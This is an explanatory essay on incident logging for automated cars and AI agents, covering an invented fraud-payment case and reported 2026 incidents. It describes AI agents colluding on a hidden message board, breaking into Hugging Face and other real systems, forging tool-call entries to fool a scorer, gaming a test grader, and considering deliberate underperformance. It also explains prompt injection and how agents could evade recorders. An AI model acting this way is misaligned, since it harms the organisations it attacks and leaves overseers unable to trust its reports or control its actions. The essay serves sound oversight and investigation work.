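- The system asks the driver to take over, for instance because of a fault or because the driver has undone the seat belt.
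- The system begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins to bring the car to a stop because the driver has not responded.
- The system detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a reason. A later amendment added entries for lane changes.

The UN working party agreed that the data store was mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, though people could also use the data to settle liability, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* requires manufacturers who want a British listing to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps it. The UN is now preparing a broader regulation on automated driving, and *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen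 and Hynd, 2025) advised the British government on what the next version of the store should hold for investigating incidents.

The current log is well designed for disputes about whether the driver or the car was in charge, but it is much less useful when everyone already knows that the car was driving.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Prosecutors said it ran over the woman and stopped, but did not detect her underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over (Local News Matters, 2024).

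The UN regulation did not apply to this car. If it had, the log would probably have shown that the automated system was in control throughout, braked, registered a collision and then began a manoeuvre to get out of traffic. Those entries would have been accurate, but they would not have explained why the car moved off with a person beneath it.

When Cruise recalled its cars that November, it explained that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The programmed response to a side collision was to pull out of traffic instead of staying in place. Engineers could work this out only because the car had stored the software's classification of the impact. A log of decisions would have included the order to pull over, but an investigator would also need a record of the misclassification that led to it.

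Winfield had imagined a similar situation on Robohub, a robotics website. After a driverless car crashes, the police do not know whether they can access its data or interpret it. In one version, the manufacturer's team arrives quickly because the car has "phoned home", and the police have little choice but to let the team in.

In San Francisco the data existed, but regulators depended on Cruise to show it to them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said that Cruise had shown it video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had played or tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had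 not pointed out the dragging. Their January 2024 report also disclosed that the Justice Department was investigating (Liedtke, 2024).

Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the regulator fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting. In November Cruise admitted to a more serious charge, providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the case under a three-year agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

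After an air accident, by contrast, investigators normally take the recorder and read it themselves, so the airline cannot choose which part of the flight they see.

### Tesla in Florida, 2019–2026

The case over Tesla's Autopilot concerned a system that steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to supervise it. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

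Tesla told Fortune (2025) before the trial that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and that a distracted driver had caused it. Its lawyers argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed. This was a strong defence if the only question was who was in control, and McGee admitted that he had been wrong to be distracted.

The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* still let the case go to a jury. In the court's view, a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers. In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and two thirds to McGee. Tesla's share of the damages, most of it punitive, came to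 $243 million.

A recording of the last five seconds could establish McGee's speed and how he was using the pedals. Jurors also needed evidence of how Tesla designed and sold the system, which no recorder in the car would hold, to judge whether Tesla should have let drivers use it on such a road and what its name led McGee to expect.

Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to order a new trial or overturn the verdict, which she said the evidence "more than supports." Insurance Journal reported at the time that Tesla was expected to appeal.

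Lawsuits are an unreliable way to make such evidence public. The family sued in April 2021, two years after the crash, and waited more than four years for a verdict. Most suits against Tesla over crashes are dismissed or settled before a jury hears them. The plaintiffs in this one were willing to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune, and the case went to trial only because Tesla refused.

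## What a recorder for an AI system would have to keep

The logs that regulators require in automated cars mainly establish whether the driver or the car was in control. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, in a loop with little or no human direction at each step. When an agent fails, investigators usually know that the machine was acting, but they need to find out why, and whether the fault lay in the model, its instructions, the software around it or something it read.

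Most of today's agents are built on language models, which read text and continue it one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, about four characters of English on average. The model cannot move money or send an email by itself. The software around it, called a scaffold, passes it information and carries out the actions specified in its output. An activity log records everything the agent received, produced and did.

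In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose what an AI agent's log should contain. They borrow aviation's idea that an accident has a chain of causes, and look for those causes in the system's design, the circumstances of the task and how the agent handled information.

Suppose a builders' merchant uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. One night the agent pays a genuine £48,000 invoice from Harlow Timber, but the money goes to a stranger's bank account. In the morning the merchant has only a bank statement and the agent's closing message, "All invoices paid." An employee may have given a bad instruction, a fraudster may have tricked the agent, the scaffold may have garbled the account number, or the supplier's record may have been wrong for months. Much like the BOAC committee in February 1954, the merchant has several possible explanations and no way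 to choose among them.

| Layer of the log | What to keep | Question after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Instructions, documents, memories and tool replies, as the model received them | Did somebody ask for this, or did something the agent read cause it? |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model writes to itself before it answers or acts | What reason did the model give? |
| Outputs | Messages to people | What did people believe the agent had done? |
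| Tool calls and results | Every request and reply, with times | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
| Scaffold | Code version, settings, inputs and outputs of each component | Did the software change what the model saw or did? |
| Model | Exact version and settings | Had the model changed, and can anyone run it again? |
| Permissions | Access rights, limits, and who granted them | Why was the agent able to do this? |
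| State of other systems | The affected records before and after | What did the agent change, and what was already wrong? |

### What the agent received

The merchant's developers have written a system prompt, the standing instructions that go into every run. It tells the agent to get a manager's approval before paying into a new bank account. That evening, an employee told the agent to pay the week's invoices. The log also contains an email with new bank details, sent by a fraudster posing as Harlow Timber.

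The investigators now know where the account number came from, but they still have to explain why the agent acted on the email despite its instructions. Ezell and colleagues discuss a real case in which the same question remained open. In 2025 security researchers disclosed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices did not establish whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

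To answer such questions, the recorder has to store the exact text sent to the model at each step, not just the parts it was assembled from. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the context often comes partly from the task, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider, which can make it difficult to reconstruct what an agent saw.

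Small parts of a model's input can have a large effect on its answer. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models about the American midterm elections in 3,000 trials, keeping the search results fixed and varying the stored "memories", short notes about the user that many assistants add to a conversation. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. An investigator with only the question and the search results would have missed the cause.

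Error messages are also inputs to the model. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, mentions a safety test called AgentHarm whose error messages displayed a folder path containing the word "benchmark", from which the model could infer that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only later.

An agent normally sends the model the whole history at each step, so storing every request in full duplicates most of the text. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives about 10 million tokens in total, or 40 MB of text, of which only 0.8 MB is new. A recorder can store each new piece once and list which pieces went into each request, provided it also records anything the scaffold cut.

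### What the agent wrote and did

The reasoning trace before the payment reads, "Harlow Timber has changed banks. I will update the record and then pay." It does not mention approval. Ezell and colleagues sort an agent's errors into four kinds: missing a piece of information, misjudging what it means, choosing badly between actions, and carrying out an action wrongly. The fourth is unlikely here because the agent did what it had planned. The trace does not show whether the agent missed the rule or disregarded it.

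The log then shows two tool calls, one that changed the supplier's bank details and one that paid the invoice. The account number in both matches the email, so the scaffold did not garble it. The recorder has to capture the call itself, because an agent's description of its actions can be wrong. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent at Oracle that reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn.

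Privacy measures can destroy this kind of evidence. Recorders often blank out sensitive values, such as bank account numbers, before storing them. If the merchant's recorder had blanked the number in the email and in the payment, nobody could tell from the log that they matched. A better method is to replace each number with a code computed from it using a secret key. Equal numbers then get the same code, so investigators can compare them without seeing the numbers themselves.

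A recorder can also store something that never happened. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes test software that extracted each decision from the agent's text. When it found none, it recorded a default, such as "investigate", without marking it as a default. The software also rewrote some of the logs and left the tool results empty, so nobody could use those logs to check whether the evidence had supported the agent's decisions. Similarly, in the staged exoskeleton accident, a row of zeros could mean a loss of power or a faulty recorder. A log should therefore mark missing values as missing.

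### The software, the model and the permissions

The merchant's investigators next look at the request that the scaffold sent to the model just before the payment. The approval rule is missing from it. The conversation had grown too long, so the scaffold had dropped the oldest text, including the part of the system prompt that contained the rule. If the log had held only the system prompt as the developers wrote it, the investigators would have concluded that the model had disobeyed the rule.

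This is why Ezell and colleagues want the inputs and outputs of each scaffold component recorded separately, including those of the filters meant to catch malicious text. Their example is a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffold shows it only some of the error messages.

Another possible cause is that the provider replaced the model the previous weekend, and that the older version would have asked about new bank details without a rule telling it to. The model name in the merchant's settings can't show whether this happened, because a provider can change the model behind a name. Hagar therefore records both the name requested and the identifier the provider returns. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different answers over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them notice changes.

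Even the developer may find it hard to tell which change to a model caused a new behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had caused this together, although each had looked beneficial on its own. Investigators need the version number and a list of what changed between versions, and usually only the developer has that list.

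The last part of the explanation is what the agent was permitted to do. Its account could change a supplier's bank details and pay any invoice, and no software enforced the approval rule, which the merchant had stated only in a prompt. The record that Vispute and Kadam propose would show this from the start of a run. It lists what the agent may do, who delegated that authority and under which access policy.

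*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, compares 16 approaches to logging. Most capture the inputs and results of model and tool calls, but fewer capture reasoning or permissions. Software can copy a call as it passes, but reasons and permissions appear in the log only if a developer arranges for it. The survey also warns that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that nobody recorded during the run.

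### The state of other systems

A log of tool calls records what the agent asked for, but it may not show what the request did to the database that received it. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

In the invented case, the supplier's record held the right account before the run and the fraudster's account afterwards, which rules out an old error. Correcting the record is more urgent than finding the cause, because otherwise the next payment to Harlow Timber will go to the fraudster.

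The merchant can now explain the payment well from the log. The account came from a fraudulent email, the scaffold dropped the rule, and the permissions allowed the payment. The investigators might still want to know whether the model had registered that the email looked suspicious. If it had, an instruction to report suspicious emails might prevent the next fraud. The trace does not mention suspicion, so they would have to look at the model's internal states.

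### The size of the internal states

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the activations. A large model may have 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning that each layer passes on 8,192 numbers. Each number typically takes two bytes:

80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

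A million tokens would therefore produce about 1.3 TB of activations, more than 300,000 times the size of the text itself, which is about 4 MB. An airliner's data recorder stores 25 hours of readings in about 140 MB, enough space for the activations of 107 tokens, or about 80 words.

The sum leaves out the numbers each layer uses internally, which would make it several times larger. The merchant's run of 200,000 tokens would need about 260 GB. One company could store that for one run, but a provider processing a billion tokens a day would produce 1.3 petabytes daily.

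Storing activations from only one layer would reduce the volume to 16 GB per million tokens, but that is still 4,000 times as much as the text, and nobody can be sure in advance which layer will matter. A recorder could instead hold recent activations in a loop and save them when something goes wrong, as a car's crash recorder does. But the loop may be overwritten before anyone notices the problem. The merchant learned of the payment the next morning, and investigators learned of the near-collision at San Francisco after the voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the event.

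Another option is to run a detector on the activations as the model produces them and keep only its score for each token. At two bytes a token, that adds 2 MB per million tokens. Investigators could use the scores to check only for what the detector's designers had thought to look for.

### Replay instead of storage

Investigators can recompute a model's activations by running the same model on its logged inputs, which is called replay. This replaces 1.3 TB of storage with 4 MB of text and some computing time. Aviation has no equivalent, because nobody can fly the accident flight again.

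A run can be replayed only if its log is complete. *Repair or Resample* (2026) describes a bundle containing every exchange with the model and the tools, the order of events, the task and the configuration. Order matters when several agents or tools work at the same time, because the same exchanges in a different order may lead to a different result.

Investigators would also need the model. A company that rents one over the internet has no copy, and the provider may retire it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure access programmes so that investigators of a serious incident can use the same version of the model in the same software environment.

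### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Running the same model on the same text twice may give different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate. The model scores every possible next token, and software usually picks one of the likelier tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but outputs can still vary.

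The rest comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. The total therefore depends on the order of addition. The chips that run language models keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time.

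In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab names the changing load on the server as the main reason a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers commonly blamed the chips, whose many processors may finish in an unpredictable order. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls this explanation incomplete, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on one chip gives results identical to the last bit.

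A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chip chooses its order of addition according to the batch size. The resulting small differences spread through the layers, but they matter only when the two highest scores are almost equal, because a change in the last digit can then reverse their order. When that happens, the software picks a different token, which becomes part of the input for every later token, so the rest of the answer may differ.

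An activity log for one customer would not normally record the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the provider combines different users' prompts without telling them, so the customer does not know what was in the batch.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company ran one prompt 1,000 times on standard software and got 80 different answers. After it rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order for any batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models. Customers depend on their provider to adopt the method.

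Investigators who want only the activations don't have to regenerate the output. They can feed the whole logged text through the model and read the activations at each token. Because the tokens are fixed, the replay can't produce different text, and the activations should differ from the originals only by rounding error. The log must contain every token, including the reasoning trace. Many providers give customers only a summary of the trace, in which case the provider would have to run the replay.

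### Playing back recorded answers

Developers also use "replay" to mean stepping through the log without running the model. Whenever the agent would have called the model or a tool, the software supplies the recorded answer. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict mode that compares each replayed event with the original and stops at the first difference.

Developers can use playback to test repairs. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, built six small failures, including a payment to a substituted account. A developer can play back the model's recorded request for the payment and run only the payment software live, with a new check added. In all six cases, their test failed with the old software and passed with the repaired version. When they played back every step, the test failed with both, because the repaired software never ran.

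This demonstration is limited because the engineers wrote the failures, the repairs and the tests together, and simulated the model's answers. In their measurements, recording took 23 millionths of a second and used at most 1.44 KB per step, while calls to a small real model took about three seconds. On these figures, time and storage are weak reasons not to log text.

The merchant cannot learn from playback whether the agent would have asked for approval if the scaffold had kept the rule. To find out, the investigators would have to run the model many times against a dummy payment system, both with the rule restored to the request and without it, and count how often the agent paid in each case. If it paid in most runs without the rule and hardly any with it, they would have strong evidence that the missing text caused the loss. Variation between runs is acceptable because the investigators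 want to know how often the agent would pay.

Wang and colleagues report that researchers rarely test causes this way. Most methods use only the log, which can suggest a plausible cause but cannot show that changing it would have changed the outcome. These tests are harder when the original action was irreversible or depended on outside systems.

### What investigators can read from activations

A full set of activations from the merchant's run would be 131 billion unlabeled numbers. Researchers have two main ways to interpret them.

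The simpler one is a probe, a formula that produces a score from a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. Researchers find the weights by training on labelled examples. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, trained probes to recognise deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same number of layers and width as the model in the calculation above. When the researchers set the threshold so that 1 percent of ordinary chat answers raised a false alarm, the probes detected 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers in their test scenarios. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

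A probe for "this email looks fraudulent" might help the merchant. But a high score would show only that the activations resembled those for fraudulent emails in the probe's training examples, not that the resemblance affected the payment.

The other approach is to trace how one part of the calculation leads to another. Anthropic published such traces of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model in March 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through it estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers reported satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work, and an agent's run may be thousands of times longer.

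These results suggest that activations can support or weaken a specific suspicion, but nobody can yet use them to fully explain why an agent acted. This is a good reason to keep the text and the model and replay the run, rather than store the activations, because investigators can then apply better tools later.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

The arithmetic example shows that a model's explanation of its method may not match the calculation, so the reasoning trace may be inaccurate too. Traces can still be very informative. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests of OpenAI's o3 in which the model wrote that it would be penalized for doing well on physics questions and should therefore answer wrongly on purpose. In another test, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. The trace was the only evidence that it had considered this, because its final answer looked the same as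 that of a model that never had.

Other traces leave out the reason that decided the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

Training can make models leave more out of their traces. Ezell and colleagues describe research at OpenAI on models that cheated on programming tasks and wrote about their plans to cheat. When researchers penalised such writing heavily during training, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving. Developers who want useful traces therefore have a reason not to punish models for what they write in them. Pilots' unions made a similar argument, with weaker evidence, against using cockpit recordings for discipline.

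Vispute and Kadam ask agents to record in fixed fields, at each step, what they intended, what they concluded from the result and how it changed their plan. They acknowledge that an agent may give a tidy explanation after the fact, or a plausible one with no content. They compare the fields to a doctor's case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful for finding mistakes. The comparison is only partly fair, because a doctor questioned later remembers the patient, while a model has only the log and may produce a new explanation.

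A trace is most useful when checked against the rest of the log. In the merchant's case, the trace includes the new bank details, and the tool calls show that the agent used them. The trace does not include the approval rule, and the request shows that the rule was missing. If the rule had been in the request, the same trace would have been much harder to interpret. A plan to do harm that appears in a trace is strong evidence, but a trace without one is only weak evidence that no such plan existed.

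Some software creates a reasoning trace when the agent did not supply one. Wang and colleagues describe a tool, Watson, that infers an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. These inferences are hypotheses, even when another model makes them, and should be labeled as such in the log.

### Recording from outside the agent

The simplest recorder is a few lines of code in the scaffold. It can easily read the agent's context, but it depends on the system it is recording. If the scaffold crashes, the log may stop too, as the cockpit voice recorder at Muan stopped when the aircraft lost power. An agent that can run commands and edit files may also be able to change or delete the log, because of a malicious instruction, by mistake during a clean-up, or as part of a plan of its own.

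Vispute and Kadam therefore add three recorders that the agent does not control. One sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and reply. Another logs each command the agent enters on the command line. The third records when files are created, changed or deleted. All three write to a folder that the agent can read but cannot alter.

After each run, a separate program compares these records with the agent's own account. It looks for actions the agent did not report, actions it reported but never took, and details that do not match, and it produces a score between 0 and 1. The engineers could catch an error like the one with Montreal and Ashburn this way. The comparison covers only actions, so it cannot confirm the agent's stated reasons.

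The three recorders have gaps. A program the agent writes could contact another computer without entering further commands or changing files, and catching that would require a recorder of network traffic. Letting the agent read the folder also seems unwise, since it could learn what the recorders miss. The specification for the robots' ethical black box is stricter and allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder.

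An external recorder can show that £48,000 left the account without showing which email or instruction led to the payment. Wang and colleagues found that most systems record from inside, a smaller group records at the boundary, and only a few do both. An agent with access to money or important files needs both kinds of record, with matching identifiers and times so that investigators can line them up.

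Developers also have to decide what happens when the recorder fails. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source "black-box recorder for AI agents". By default, if the recorder hits an error, the agent carries on without it. This is sensible for an agent that drafts letters, but a fault in the merchant's recorder could leave the payment unrecorded. The merchant could allow limited work until somebody repaired the recorder, as the American rule of 1957 did for aircraft. The agent could still read invoices but not pay them.

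### Tamper-evident logs

An outside recorder keeps the agent away from the log, but the company's staff may still be able to edit it. A tamper-evident log is designed to let anyone who checks it detect changes, though it does not prevent them.

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short code, typically 32 bytes long. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same code.

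In a hash chain, the recorder computes each code from the new entry together with the previous code:

code 1 = hash(entry 1)
code 2 = hash(code 1, entry 2)
code 3 = hash(code 2, entry 3)

Suppose a manager at the merchant edits entry 2 to add an approval that nobody gave. Code 2 and all the codes after it no longer match. The manager could recompute them all, which is the weakness of the simple checksum in the robots' specification. The recorder therefore regularly sends the latest code to somebody outside the manager's control, such as an auditor, whose copy will not match the recomputed chain.

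A Merkle tree instead hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and continues until a single code remains. With a million entries this takes 20 rounds. To prove that one entry belongs to the log, a company has to supply the entry and 20 codes, which total 640 bytes. The merchant could show its bank the payment entry without disclosing anything about its other suppliers.

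The recorder that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes adds two protections to such a tree. A digital signature shows whose key sealed the record, and a timestamp from an independent service shows that the record existed by a certain time. An intact record can still be untrustworthy, for instance if nobody can establish who owns the key.

None of this guarantees that the entries are true. If the recorder stores a default decision as a real one, the chain will preserve the mistake. A company could also leave entries out before sealing the log. Numbering every entry helps because a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. The regular "heartbeat" entry that the exoskeleton investigators recommended also helps.

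The auditor's 32 bytes reveal nothing about the merchant's business, which makes the arrangement easy to accept, but they cannot be used to restore a log that the merchant has deleted. The auditor could prove that a record had existed and that the merchant could no longer produce it, but the investigators would still not know why the agent paid the wrong account. To find out, they would need a complete copy kept by somebody other than the merchant.

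## What the logs showed after the AI agent incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. In one case, hundreds of agents had worked together. Both companies had kept activity logs of the runs, which they call transcripts, so these cases are the best evidence so far of how useful such logs are to investigators.

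### The July attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws in software. They ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products so that the test would measure the models' full ability.

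Hugging Face's security team reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruders' actions from its own logs. OpenAI had the transcripts, alerts from its monitoring software, and a message board that the agents had made in part of a software package store they shared.

OpenAI's staff had seen some of this evidence before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using such a board and had reached the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were also using the store to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the store, so they shut it down and saved its contents. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that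 the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the board or see why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. On 27 June, the responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing but failed to act.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it.

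On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software raised another alert, about activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Nobody connected it with Hugging Face until the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the network name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they realised they were investigating the same incident only when they compared it, nine days after the attack began.

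### What METR could see

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

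The investigators mainly received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with complete reasoning traces. The copy held about 1.2 million entries, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The investigators could not run the model that did most of the damage. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and had since deactivated and encrypted. The investigators could read what these agents had written, but they could not change one message in an agent's history and rerun the agent to see whether it would still have joined the attack.

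OpenAI first gave the investigators a two-day visit and about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators complained about gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected more broadly and including some from the first set. The larger set let the investigators correct at least one basic mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

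OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover. The agreed period began on 26 June, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine the message boards of May, the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems, or the company's handling of the alerts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the reasoning traces. They stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

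A reader who commented on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral party to have the access that the NTSB gets after an air accident, by law if necessary. Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set an excellent precedent, but they acknowledged that while drafting and editing they had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Air accident investigators don't need an invitation, so they don't have to consider this.

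### What the transcripts settled

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged messages on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their reasoning traces showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

The traces also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had been given an unsolvable task, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as a pass. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject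 any agent that had obtained the text in the wrong way, so they did not expect a stolen answer to help them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

Someone with only Hugging Face's logs would have seen agents collecting data about a test and could reasonably have concluded that the agents wanted the answers. This is a strong argument for keeping reasoning traces, even though the traces can leave out the real reason for an action.

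The two reports published on 26 August still differ on this point. OpenAI wrote that agents had inferred Hugging Face might hold solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The accounts may describe different stages, because on 8 July agents were asking one another for test material hosted on Hugging Face. The attack began three days later, after work on the scorer had come to dominate the board.

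The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because these questions were outside their remit. METR expects a full investigation of such questions to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators also did not test OpenAI's claim that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation and asked OpenAI for details, according to *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026).

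### Gaps, false entries and unreliable readers

Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them, and estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest disappeared when individual agents' software environments reset.

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Since 1958, American rules have required flight recorders to store the time, and storing the time of each agent action would have taken few resources.

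At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false tool-call entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. In one, the agent appeared to ask the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". The agents were looking for ways to fool the scorer, and none of the reasoning that the investigators saw mentioned deceiving people. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to notice.

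A tamper-evident log would have preserved these forgeries without exposing them. To catch them, investigators would have needed a second record that the agents could not reach. The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they could not rule it out.

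The volume of text was the greater difficulty. There were about 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to several million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read a five-million-token transcript. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

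The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. An investigator can have another company's model read the transcripts, or compare the results from several models, but only if the developer allows the transcripts to leave its systems.

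### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had taken part in the attack. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases, and by the next day it had found three, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The search covered 141,006 runs.

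Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet. The machines did have access, although the models had been told otherwise. In six runs, models entered the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of these runs was in April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped.

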